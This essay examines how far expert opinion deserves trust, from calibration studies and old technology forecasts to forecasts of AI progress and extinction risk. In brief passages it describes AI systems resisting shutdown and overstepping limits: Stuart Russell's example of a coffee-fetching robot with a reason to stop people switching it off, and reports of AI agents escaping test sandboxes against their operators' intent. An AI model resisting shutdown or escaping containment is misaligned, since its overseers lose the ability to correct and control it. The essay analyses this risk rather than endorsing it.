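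Organisers can use the scores to give better experts more weight. They can also improve a forecast by choosing a better way to combine opinions. In one study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200. The plain average of the experts' middle figures was 533, because a few very high guesses pulled it up. Cooke's team came quite close to 200 by combining the experts' whole ranges of uncertainty and taking the middle of the result. Over all the questions, the plain average's typical error was 1.46 times that of this method, and 1.65 times that of a version that gave the better-scoring experts more weight.

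In *Wisdom or Madness*, Cooke (2025) studied 40 large panels with 698 experts and found that panels whose members agreed were not reliably more accurate. Experts who agreed with the rest of their panel tended to be the better ones if the panel was well calibrated overall, and the worse ones if it wasn't. He advises people who want better forecasts to "look for better experts not bigger crowds". Organisers convene these panels when research hasn't settled a question, so the finding doesn't weaken the case for trusting a consensus like the one on climate change.

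### Regular patterns and prompt feedback

The psychologists Gary Klein and Daniel Kahneman, who had long disagreed about experts, explained much of this pattern in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). Klein admired the intuition of people such as firefighters, and described a lieutenant who felt that something was wrong in a burning house and ordered his men out moments before the floor collapsed. Kahneman had spent his career studying errors of judgment. They agreed that an intuition deserves trust only if the subject is regular enough for the available signs to indicate what will happen, and the person has had long practice with prompt, clear feedback. An expert's confidence is not a reliable sign that either condition is met.

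Weather forecasters meet both conditions. Air pressure and cloud follow stable physical laws, and a forecaster who gives rain tomorrow a 70% chance finds out within a day whether it rained, then does it again, hundreds of times a year. In the 1970s Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler compared American forecasters' stated chances of rain with what followed, and the two matched closely. (The forecasters had computer models to help them, but they improved on the models' forecasts.)

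A political pundit has neither recurring patterns to learn from nor prompt feedback on forecasts. No two revolutions are much alike, and a forecast about the next decade can't be checked for ten years. By then, the pundit can say that the forecast was nearly right or that an unforeseeable event kept it from coming true.

The same profession can meet the conditions for one task and fail them for another. A doctor sees many rashes and often learns from a test or the next visit what each one was. But doctors have been poor at predicting how long dying patients will live. In 2000, Nicholas Christakis and Elizabeth Lamont published a study of doctors' survival predictions for 468 patients entering hospices in Chicago. Only 20% of the predictions were within a third of the actual survival time, and overall the doctors overestimated survival about fivefold. A patient can therefore reasonably trust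 a doctor's diagnosis while doubting the same doctor's survival forecast.

In a later paper, *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, Mizrahi argues that experts also share most of the biases of novices. In one study he cites, the asking price of a house swayed estate agents' valuations, just as it swayed students'. That is a good reason to hide the asking price from an agent. But an agent can share this bias and still value houses more accurately than a student, just as a bathroom scale that always reads a kilogram too high is still far more accurate than a guess.

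Kahneman and Klein's conditions apply to intuitive judgments. An astronomer can predict an eclipse a century ahead without feedback on forecasts that long, because she calculates it from laws that others have tested thoroughly. A listener can therefore ask whether a forecast rests on practice with feedback, on a well-tested theory or on neither. Forecasts about new technology often rest on neither, since nobody has worked with the technology yet.

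### Flight and atomic energy

In December 1896 Lord Kelvin, who was so wrong about the age of the Earth, declined to join the Aeronautical Society, writing that he had "not the smallest molecule of faith in aerial navigation other than ballooning". He is also famous for supposedly declaring in 1895 that heavier-than-air flying machines are impossible, but nobody seems to have found a source from that year for those words. Élisabeth Teissier's version has him reasoning that metal is heavier than air, which makes him sound sillier than he was.

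The American astronomer Simon Newcomb argued from geometry in *Is the Airship Coming?* (1901). If an engineer doubles every dimension of a flying machine, its wings have four times the area but it weighs eight times as much, so each square metre of wing must carry twice the load. Newcomb concluded that birds can fly because they are small, and that a machine big enough for a man would need some new metal or new force. In October 1903 he suggested that flight might be among the problems that people can never solve, two months before the Wright brothers flew on 17 December.

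Newcomb's geometry was correct, and it is why large aircraft have to fly fast. A wing's lift grows with the square of its speed, and petrol engines had recently become light enough to provide that speed. Newcomb and Kelvin knew physics well, but neither worked on flying machines. People who did thought that flight was possible, including Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, who had flown an unmanned steam-driven model for about a kilometre in 1896. A listener who asked either Walton's field question or his consistency question would have had reason to be cautious.

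They would have been less useful against Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus. On 11 September 1933 he told a scientific meeting in Leicester that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was talking "moonshine". He had a good reason to think so, because physicists were splitting atoms by firing charged particles at them, and so few particles hit a nucleus that the process used far more energy than it released.

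The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard read about the speech in *The Times* and was annoyed. Within weeks he had thought of a way round Rutherford's argument. Neutrons have no charge, so nuclei don't repel them, and an element that released two neutrons whenever it absorbed one would sustain the reaction. He didn't know of any such element. In December 1938 chemists in Berlin split uranium, which turned out to have this property, and the first reactor ran in Chicago on 2 December 1942, nine years after the speech.

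Rutherford may have been less certain than the quotation suggests. The historian John Jenkin has argued that Rutherford privately advised a senior British official to keep an eye on the subject. Either way, Rutherford had shown only that one method wouldn't work. A listener who asked Walton's backup evidence question, in this case why atomic power was impossible, would have heard about the trouble with charged particles and could have asked whether there was any other kind.

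### Clarke's law

The science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke collected such cases in *Profiles of the Future* (1962). He concluded that a distinguished but elderly scientist is almost certainly right when he says that something is possible, and very probably wrong when he says that something is impossible. People now call this Clarke's first law.

The second half of Clarke's law doesn't follow from his examples, for the same reason that Galileo's fame doesn't show how often rejected claims are true. Clarke picked statements that had failed. Scientists' correct judgments that something is impossible are rarely retold as examples of foresight. In 1775, for instance, the French Academy of Sciences announced that it would no longer examine designs for perpetual motion machines, and no inventor has proved it wrong since.

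Isaac Asimov, a biochemist and science fiction writer, wrote in 1977 that when the public fervently supports an idea that distinguished elderly scientists reject, the scientists are probably right.

The perpetual motion case also suggests a better guide than the scientist's age. A claim that something is impossible is much stronger evidence when a well-tested law rules it out than when the speaker can't see how to do it. The Academy's judgment agreed with what physicists later established as the conservation of energy, and any machine that broke that law would overturn most of physics. Newcomb and Rutherford knew that the methods they had considered would fail, but they knew of no law that forbids flight or atomic power.

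The first half of Clarke's law has a different weakness, since it doesn't say when something possible will happen. In 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that people would learn to release fusion energy in a controlled way within two decades. In 2022 a laboratory in California got more energy out of a fusion experiment than its lasers had delivered to the fuel. Bhabha was right that it could happen but wrong by nearly half a century about when, and building a power station that sells fusion energy is harder still.

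### Forecasts that nobody chose for their mistakes

A few researchers have avoided Clarke's problem by scoring whole sets of old forecasts. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American research organisation, published a list of 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by 2000. Some now look accurate, such as two-way pocket phones and home computers that communicate with the outside world. The list also included artificial moons to light large areas at night, human hibernation and programmed dreams.

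Richard Albright had a panel judge the list for *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002). The panel considered fewer than half of the forecasts good and on time, but about 80% of those about computers and communications were correct. Albright attributed their success to steady trends that were already visible, above all the falling cost of computing. Kahn and Wiener had no similar trend to follow for hibernation.

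A score of just under half is better than chance, because most inventions that people could have named in 1967 did not arrive by 2000. But the two men were overconfident, since they had called all 100 inventions on their list very likely.

*An Examination of Factors Affecting Accuracy in Technology Forecasts* (2013), by Shannon Fye and colleagues, gathered forecasts from many sources and compared nine features that might affect their accuracy. Only two made a statistically significant difference. Forecasts were more accurate when they covered shorter periods and when they used quantitative methods, such as extending a trend, instead of opinion. But a larger share of the events forecast by experts had happened than of those forecast by quantitative methods. Fye's team concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will occur and quantitative methods are best at predicting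 when. They also found that forecasters guessed too late about as often as too early, contrary to the common belief that they are always too optimistic.

In 2021 Jing Meng, Rupert Way and colleagues made a more exact comparison, using forecasts of 2019 costs for energy technologies such as solar panels, wind turbines and nuclear power. Some forecasts came from experts, and the researchers produced the others by applying simple rules to older data. One of these rules, Wright's law, holds that a product's cost falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number ever made doubles. If that percentage is 20, then ten doublings, or about a thousandfold increase in that total, cut the cost to about 11% of what it was (0.8¹⁰).

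The true costs were within the rules' 90% ranges much more often than within the experts'. The experts, like those in Cooke's panels, were too sure of their figures. But nearly all the forecasts, from both the rules and the experts, underestimated how much costs would fall. A trend is a good starting point, but extrapolating it can't account for a change such as governments deciding to subsidise solar power on a huge scale.

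### Whether, when and with what effects

The Wright brothers knew more about flying machines than anyone else alive. They were right that powered flight was possible, but wrong about when it would happen and how it would affect the world. Wilbur later admitted that in 1901 he had told Orville that people wouldn't fly for fifty years, and said he had distrusted his own predictions ever since. In 1917, with aircraft fighting over France, Orville wrote that he and his brother had expected their invention to make further wars practically impossible.

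Whether a machine is possible is mainly a question about nature. If a tested law settles the question, a physicist can often answer it well, and if no law does, an engineer who has built something similar often can. When the machine will arrive also depends on money, competing projects and problems nobody has met yet, so past rates of progress are usually a better guide than one inventor's feeling. Its effects depend on how millions of people choose to use it, which is closer to the subjects that Tetlock's experts and the social scientists forecast poorly. In Ballantyne's terms, the whole subject is hybridized, and even a brilliant engineer is trespassing when she describes the society her invention will create.

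In 1975 *Business Week* asked specialists about the office of the future. George Pake, who ran Xerox's research centre in California, expected that within twenty years he would have a screen and keyboard on his desk and would use them to read his files and mail. He was right about the technology and the date, and he admitted that he didn't know how much printed paper he would still want. Vincent Giuliano, a consultant, was less careful and thought that offices would be using less paper by 1980. Paper use kept rising for at least another two decades, partly because the new machines made printing easy. Abigail Sellen and Richard Harper reported in *The Myth of the Paperless Office* (2001) that when an organisation introduced email, its paper use rose by an average of 40%.

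## Expert opinion in the dispute over the future of AI

Forecasts about artificial intelligence combine three questions: whether a machine is possible, when it will arrive and how it will affect the world. The Wright brothers answered some of these questions much better than others, and no single profession studies all of them. Machine-learning researchers, company leaders, economists and superforecasters each have some claim to be the experts, and they disagree both across and within these groups.

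### Who the experts are

Machine-learning researchers know the methods best, but many of them seem to have no settled view of where the methods lead. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. The median date for an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers was 2047, but the median date for every *occupation* was 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so the two dates should be nearly the same. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of such forecasts, lists this sensitivity to wording among the known faults of expert surveys, along with the possibility that researchers who are optimistic about the field may be more likely to take part.

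AI company leaders and their staff use models that the public hasn't seen, but they also profit when people expect great things of AI. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared American adults with the staff of the AI company Anthropic. Among the staff, 91% expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. Over half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their own work by then, compared with 5% of American workers. The staff may know something the public doesn't, be enthusiasts, or do the kind of work that suits AI best.

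Economists study how new tools change output and jobs, which most AI researchers don't. In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise American productivity by no more than about 0.7% over ten years. An AI researcher who knows what the next model can do might expect far more, but both would be judging partly outside their own fields. The question is hybridized, in Ballantyne's terms, so a listener should ask which part of it an expert is answering.

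Superforecasters earned that title by accurately forecasting other subjects, mostly political events a few months away. Nobody could know in advance whether their skill would carry over to AI, but some of their AI forecasts can now be checked against what happened.

### How the forecasts have turned out

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, an American non-profit, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and experts on AI, climate, nuclear weapons and disease answered 172 questions about threats to humanity. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the forecasts on the first 38 questions with known answers. Four of these questions were about tests of AI, and the table shows the probability each group had given to the actual result.

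| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups expected slower progress, the superforecasters especially. The experts gave each result two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the four results were independent, these ratios could be multiplied, and together the results would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But all four followed from the same rapid improvement in AI models, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four.

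The experts also expected more progress in other technologies, and there they did worse. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Perhaps specialists tend to expect a lot of progress in their own field, and AI happened to be a field that progressed quickly. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both were far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public, but the typical individual in either group did no better than a rule that extended the current trend.

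The institute has since set up *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), or LEAP, a monthly survey of computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry, superforecasters and the public. Late in 2025, the panel's median expert expected the best AI score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. That was five years earlier than the median forecast, but a reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five.

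In the spring of 2026, the panel's forecasts still lagged behind AI progress. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures the longest software tasks a model can complete at least 80% of the time, based on how long the tasks take skilled humans. The median forecasts of this length for the end of 2026 were between 3 and 4 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that a model had already reached 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, three days before the survey closed.

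In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, a British writer who co-founded the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, compared forecasts from many sources with 18 months of progress. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most. AI experts had underestimated it less, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd himself had forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but AI reached 94% in September.

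Todd chose which forecasts to score after he knew how they had turned out. He had also argued in 2025 that human-level AI might arrive by 2030, which gave him some reason to look for forecasts that were too slow. But the tournament and the LEAP panel fixed their questions in advance, and their results also suggest that forecasts of AI progress were too slow.

Some forecasters did much better. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, scored 421 people who had forecast how AI would perform on five tests by the end of 2025. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They were also almost exactly right about a test of machine-learning research, but a little too optimistic about a coding test (forecast 88%, result 81%) and too pessimistic about a cybersecurity test (forecast 62%, result 82%). They greatly underestimated revenue, expecting three leading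 companies to earn $16 billion a year when the figure was $30.4 billion.

These 421 people were not typical experts. Most joined through a newsletter and social media posts about AI progress, and half thought machines would outdo people at every task by 2030. Within the group, those who expected this by 2030 were no more accurate in their forecasts for 2025 than those who expected it later, so the results give no reason to trust people more because they expect human-level AI soon.

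Forecasts of AI's effects on society have fared differently. Todd notes that most forecasters, himself included, expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and they were right. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI, wrote a year-by-year story of AI up to 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, call his account of the technology "eerily accurate" but say he mostly got the social effects wrong, which he has conceded.

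Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies most of today's AI, made the best-known mistake of this kind. In 2016 he said that people should stop training radiologists, because within five years, or perhaps ten, AI would read scans better than they could. Hospitals kept hiring radiologists, and in 2025 the Mayo Clinic employed 55% more of them than in 2016. Hinton told *The New York Times* in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images. He had no special knowledge of the rest of a radiologist's job, which includes advising other doctors, performing procedures and answering for the diagnosis.

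Forecasters have sometimes overestimated the pace of technical progress in AI. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of the field, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and prove an important new theorem. A computer first beat the world chess champion in a match in 1997. Correcting today's forecasts for the errors of the 1950s would move the predicted dates later, but correcting for the errors of the 2020s would move them earlier.

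### The case of mathematics

The theorem took longer than the chess, but AI began solving famous problems decades before most experts expected. The best-known targets were the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. Only one had been solved by 2025, without AI. Todd reports that in December 2024 AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed more than 1,000 AI researchers who had published at top conferences. Their median estimate for when AI would solve an unsolved problem such as one of these was about 2054.

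Other groups' forecasts were only slightly less far out. On the forecasting website Metaculus (2024), 17 people gave a median date of December 2035 for an AI solving a Millennium problem on its own and having the proof published. In 2025, the median LEAP expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81% or more, and another quarter put it at 30% or less. Todd gave it a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

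AI models had by then moved quickly through school mathematics. According to *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), a mathematician's essay, Google DeepMind's systems scored 28 out of 42 points at the Mathematical Olympiad in 2024, a silver-medal score, and 35 in 2025, a gold-medal score. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 80-year-old conjecture about geometry, and in July, Fortune (2026) reported, Anthropic's Claude settled the Jacobian conjecture. In September OpenAI published its AI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, on the equations of fluid flow, and by October, Todd notes, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis that month, and in November researchers used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers.

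The researchers could give a median of 2054 and still think a solution possible by 2026. If they thought a solution equally likely in each year that AI had not yet found one, a median 30 years away would imply about a 4% chance of one by November 2026, the month of the Riemann proof. Events that unlikely do sometimes happen, so the forecast looks bad mainly because so many other forecasts about AI and mathematics missed in the same direction.

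Todd gives two reasons for his own mistake. He expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having a new idea. He also misread the test scores. On a steady trend, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%, so a model that scores 4% is much closer to 50% than it looks.

Another reason probably lies in mathematics itself. A program can check a formal proof quickly, so developers can train a model on huge numbers of attempts and correct it each time. This is the prompt feedback that Kahneman and Klein thought people need for reliable intuition. The researchers who answered the survey had no such feedback on questions about the 2050s, and most of them were not mathematicians. It is also unusually easy to turn ability into results in mathematics, since a correct proof is finished as soon as someone has checked it. This is much less true of radiology,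 which is a reason not to assume that every other forecast about AI is as far off as the one about mathematics.

### Company leaders and their interests

Company leaders came close in Todd's scoring, although they had the strongest motive to exaggerate. His rule of thumb is that their six-month predictions usually took six to 18 months to come true. In March 2025, for example, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Six months later, most programmers outside the AI companies were still writing much more than 10% of their code themselves.

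This record doesn't prove that the leaders were unbiased. Todd scored their forecasts over a period of fast progress, when a leader who would have promised fast progress regardless would have done well. To tell knowledge from salesmanship, a listener would also need the leaders' forecasts from a slow period.

However, people inside the companies have evidence that outsiders lack. In the summer of 2026 The Decoder, a technology news site, wrote that the remaining Millennium problems were as far out of reach for AI as for humans. The article also said that Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, believed more computing power could change that. Brown's opinion suited his employer, but within weeks OpenAI published its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem.

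A speaker's stake in a question is a reason to give their claims less weight, but not to believe the opposite. People who took AI companies' optimism as a sign that progress would be slow made a bigger mistake than those who believed the companies.

The companies' interest is harder to identify when their own people warn of danger. Some critics think that such warnings are advertising, because saying a product could end the world makes it sound powerful. When he resigned in September 2026, Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, denied that the warnings were a marketing stunt. In a post that Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces, he wrote that those who make AI "earnestly believe" it might wipe out humanity before 2030, and that executives softened their language in public.

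*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the means of deliberately slowing automated AI research. By July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies had signed it, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Many of them would lose money in a slowdown, so their signatures are better evidence than endorsements that serve the signer's interests. But they asked only for the ability to slow down, which puts much less of their money at risk than asking for a slowdown would.

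### "Leading researchers fear catastrophe, so the risk is serious"

The most famous warning came in May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a statement of a single sentence. It held that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton signed it, as did Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of the field, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. People who cite it usually have an argument like this in mind:

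1. Hinton, Bengio and many other leading AI researchers believe that AI could cause human extinction.
2. They are experts on AI.
3. Whether AI could cause human extinction is a question for experts on AI.
4. They mean what they say, and most other experts agree with them.
5. So the risk is serious.

Hardly anyone disputes the first two premises. There is also good evidence that Hinton, at least, was sincere, since he left Google that month to speak freely.

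The third premise is only partly true. AI researchers can judge whether a future model might pursue goals that its makers didn't intend. Predicting extinction also requires judging what companies would let the model control, how governments would respond and how much harm it could do before people stopped it. Gary Marcus, an American psychologist and critic of the AI companies, applies the field question to Coxon in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026). He accepts Coxon as a witness to what people at OpenAI and Anthropic think, but holds that some of Coxon's claims lie outside his expertise.

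The fourth premise is false as it stands, because AI researchers are divided. Hinton and Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Yann LeCun, who told Fortune in October 2026 that he had "zero concerns" about human extinction. (Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, also covers LeCun's plans for his new company, AMI Labs, so he is not a disinterested party either.)

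Surveys show the same division. In the one by Grace and colleagues, between 38% and 51% of researchers, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. A survey of 4,260 researchers by University College London, taken in the summer of 2024, sounds more cheerful. Tech Brew (2025) reports that 54% of them thought AI had more benefits than risks and only 9% the reverse. When the same team asked what worried researchers most, existential risk was not the main answer, according to the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*

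The two surveys are compatible, because a researcher can expect AI to do more good than harm, worry most about misinformation since it is already happening, and still put the chance of extinction at 10%. Opinion may have shifted since then. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems.

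LeCun has long argued that intelligence doesn't bring a wish to dominate. He says people compete for power because they evolved as social animals, and engineers need not build that drive into a machine. The Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell replied in 2019 that a machine could be dangerous without such a wish. A robot told to fetch the coffee has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off, because it can't fetch the coffee once it is switched off. Who is right depends on whether engineers can give machines goals that don't have this effect, and neither man's general argument settles that.

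More recently, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) have done things their operators didn't intend. In *'I think he's completely deluded'*, Constantin (2026) reports that LeCun blames leaks in sandboxes, the closed environments where developers test agents. Leaks may explain how the agents got out, but not why they did, and a more capable agent will probably find more of them. LeCun could answer that people build sandboxes and can build better ones.

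Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, object to the inference from what AI can do to the harm it will do. They argue that AI does good or harm only when people put it to use, which happens slowly and gives companies and governments many chances to intervene. They also argue that many of the limits on what an AI system can do lie outside the system, so it can't remove them just by improving itself. AI's small effect on GDP fits this view, as does what happened to radiologists after Hinton's prediction. AI companies' revenue fits it less well, since people have paid for AI much sooner than even enthusiasts expected. The argument is also less reassuring about an AI agent that acts before anybody has decided to put it to use.

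The two also deny that anyone can put a useful number on the risk. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an earlier essay in their newsletter, they consider three ways to estimate a probability. The first is to count past cases, as insurers do with accidents, but AI has never caused an extinction and no past event is much like it. The second is to calculate from physical laws, as astronomers do with an asteroid's path, but no such laws cover AI and society. The third is personal judgment, which they regard as guessing a number. They also argue that nobody can check a forecaster's skill with very unlikely events, because if someone says 1% when the true probability is one in a million, the outcome will hardly ever reveal the error.

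In the comments on the newsletter, then called AI Snake Oil, Aryeh Englander replied that if the forecasts are too unreliable to justify restricting AI, they are also too unreliable to show that restrictions are unnecessary or harmful. He favoured policies that would make sense over a wide range of estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor's recommendation is rather similar. They want governments to prepare for many kinds of trouble instead of trying to predict which will come.

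The argument does support a weaker conclusion. In December 2024 Hinton put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within thirty years at between 10% and 20%. A listener who considers LeCun nine times as likely to be right as Hinton, and treats LeCun's estimate as zero, should still put the risk at about 1.5%, a tenth of the midpoint of Hinton's range. Most people would call a risk of human extinction that large serious. The figure is only as reliable as the guesses behind it, but a listener can get it close to zero only by being nearly certain that the worried experts are wrong.

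### "Experts have been wrong, so ignore them"

People who distrust these warnings often point to the experts' record. Written out, their argument runs:

1. AI experts have often been wrong about the future of AI.
2. People who have often been wrong about a subject provide no evidence about it.
3. So their warnings provide no evidence that AI is dangerous.
4. So there is nothing to worry about.

The first premise is true, but the second is false because a source can err often and still be better than nothing. The experts in the 2022 tournament gave low probabilities to what AI later did, but the superforecasters gave even lower ones, and Todd found that the public also did worse than the experts. Someone who ignores experts must form a view of AI some other way, and the alternatives, except for extrapolating trends, have a poorer record.

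In recent years, experts have mostly expected AI breakthroughs to come later than they did. Correcting for that error would make powerful AI seem closer, with less time to make it safe. If experts had instead kept predicting breakthroughs that never came, a listener would have a reason to discount their fears about powerful AI.

The fourth step would not follow even if the third were sound, because an unreliable warning, like a drunken doctor's diagnosis, may still be true. The argument works only for someone who already has other reasons to think AI is safe.

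A listener also can't work out which dissenter to believe just from knowing that experts make errors. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people predicting that AI would soon solve problems of the Millennium kind. Marcus called that forecast "pure fantasy". Both men disagreed with the typical AI researcher, who didn't expect a solution within a year or two but didn't consider it a fantasy either. A listener who knew only that researchers are often wrong could have followed either man.

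In 2020, the AI researcher Christian Szegedy argued that computers should surpass people at proving theorems by 2030, since they had surpassed people at chess in the 1990s and at Go in the 2010s. According to *Calabi-Yau at 50*, mathematicians took this for a joke because it rested on two data points. The forecast now looks too cautious, but a listener in 2020 would have been right to give the argument little weight.

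One mistake does not discredit everything a dissenter says. In 2022 LeCun said that no model trained only on text would ever learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Such models soon answered questions like this correctly. His mistake is a reason to doubt his claims about what language models will never do, but a much weaker reason to doubt his view that engineers can keep AI under control. Similarly, Marcus's mistake about mathematics is weak evidence about whether he is right to reject Coxon's warning.

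### Current estimates of the danger

In May and June 2026 the LEAP panel estimated the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of all people die within five years. The question described two futures. In one, progress by 2030 is slow and AI is only a capable assistant. In the other, progress is rapid and AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives these medians for the experts:

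| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Part of the dispute about danger is therefore about how fast AI will progress. Someone who accepts these figures and gives rapid progress a 25% chance, with slow progress otherwise, should put the risk by 2100 at about 4%. If she raises the chance of rapid progress to 75%, her estimate of the risk rises to 8%, although she hasn't changed her mind about how dangerous either future is.

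The panel remains fairly cautious about how fast AI will advance. In the spring of 2026, its median expert thought it 80% likely that, before 2100, most panel members would agree that artificial general intelligence exists. The panel defined this as an affordable system that outperforms nine in ten professionals at nearly all the tasks of every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming that happens, the median forecast for the date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. Given how the panel's short-term forecasts have turned out, those dates are more likely to be too late than too early, though a few wrong forecasts of test scores are weak evidence about a milestone this broad.

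Many AI safety researchers are more worried than the panel. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the risk of extinction from AI at 10% or more, a figure he called "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, formerly of OpenAI, sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. People who think the danger is great are more likely to go into AI safety, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the same agreement among researchers who started with no opinion.

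In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on the questions that have come due did not show whom to trust on the ones that haven't. The typical AI expert there put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at about 3%, and the typical superforecaster put it at about 0.4%. When the institute compared people's accuracy on the first 38 questions with their views on long-term risk, the correlations were all close to zero. The experts' better record on AI tests therefore doesn't show that 3% is the better estimate. The 38 questions were a small sample and many had nothing to do with AI, so a connection may still appear when more questions come due in 2030.

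*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the two groups also failed to persuade each other much, even though they had four months and a financial incentive to do so. This suggests that they didn't disagree for lack of hearing each other's arguments. They probably began with different priors, for instance about how often people have foreseen a disaster that had never happened before, and a few years of AI test scores do little to change those priors.

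### AI systems as forecasters

Listeners can now consult AI systems as well as people about such questions. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares the accuracy of their forecasts. Some of its questions come from regularly updated data, such as share prices or counts of armed clashes, and others from prediction sites, where people trade or vote on single events. In July 2026 the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in accuracy. A system from Cassi AI was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median on the prediction-site questions.

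Good Judgment, the company that grew out of Tetlock's winning team, has disputed the comparison. It points out in *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* that the superforecasters answered their questions in mid-2024, under severe time pressure, while the AI systems are answering different ones. The institute adjusts the scores for difficulty, but the two groups still haven't competed on the same questions. Developers also now know where the data questions come from and can prepare for them. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the result, but the institute concedes the first point and planned a new round with superforecasters for the autumn.

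A system can also do well on the prediction-site questions by looking up the price at which people are trading and copying it. Its forecast may then be accurate, but it adds nothing for someone who has already seen the price. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, also from July 2026, put the best human forecasters still narrowly ahead and predicted that AI would catch up in about six months.

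Few human experts can be tested as thoroughly as AI systems. Anyone can give a system thousands of short-term questions, score the answers, and learn quite precisely how well calibrated it is on such questions. But no system has a track record on extinction, or on anything else that takes decades to resolve, and the tournament produced no evidence that short-term accuracy carries over to long-term questions. Asking ten systems instead of one would help less than it seems, because they have learned from much the same text, including the forecasts of the experts who disagree.
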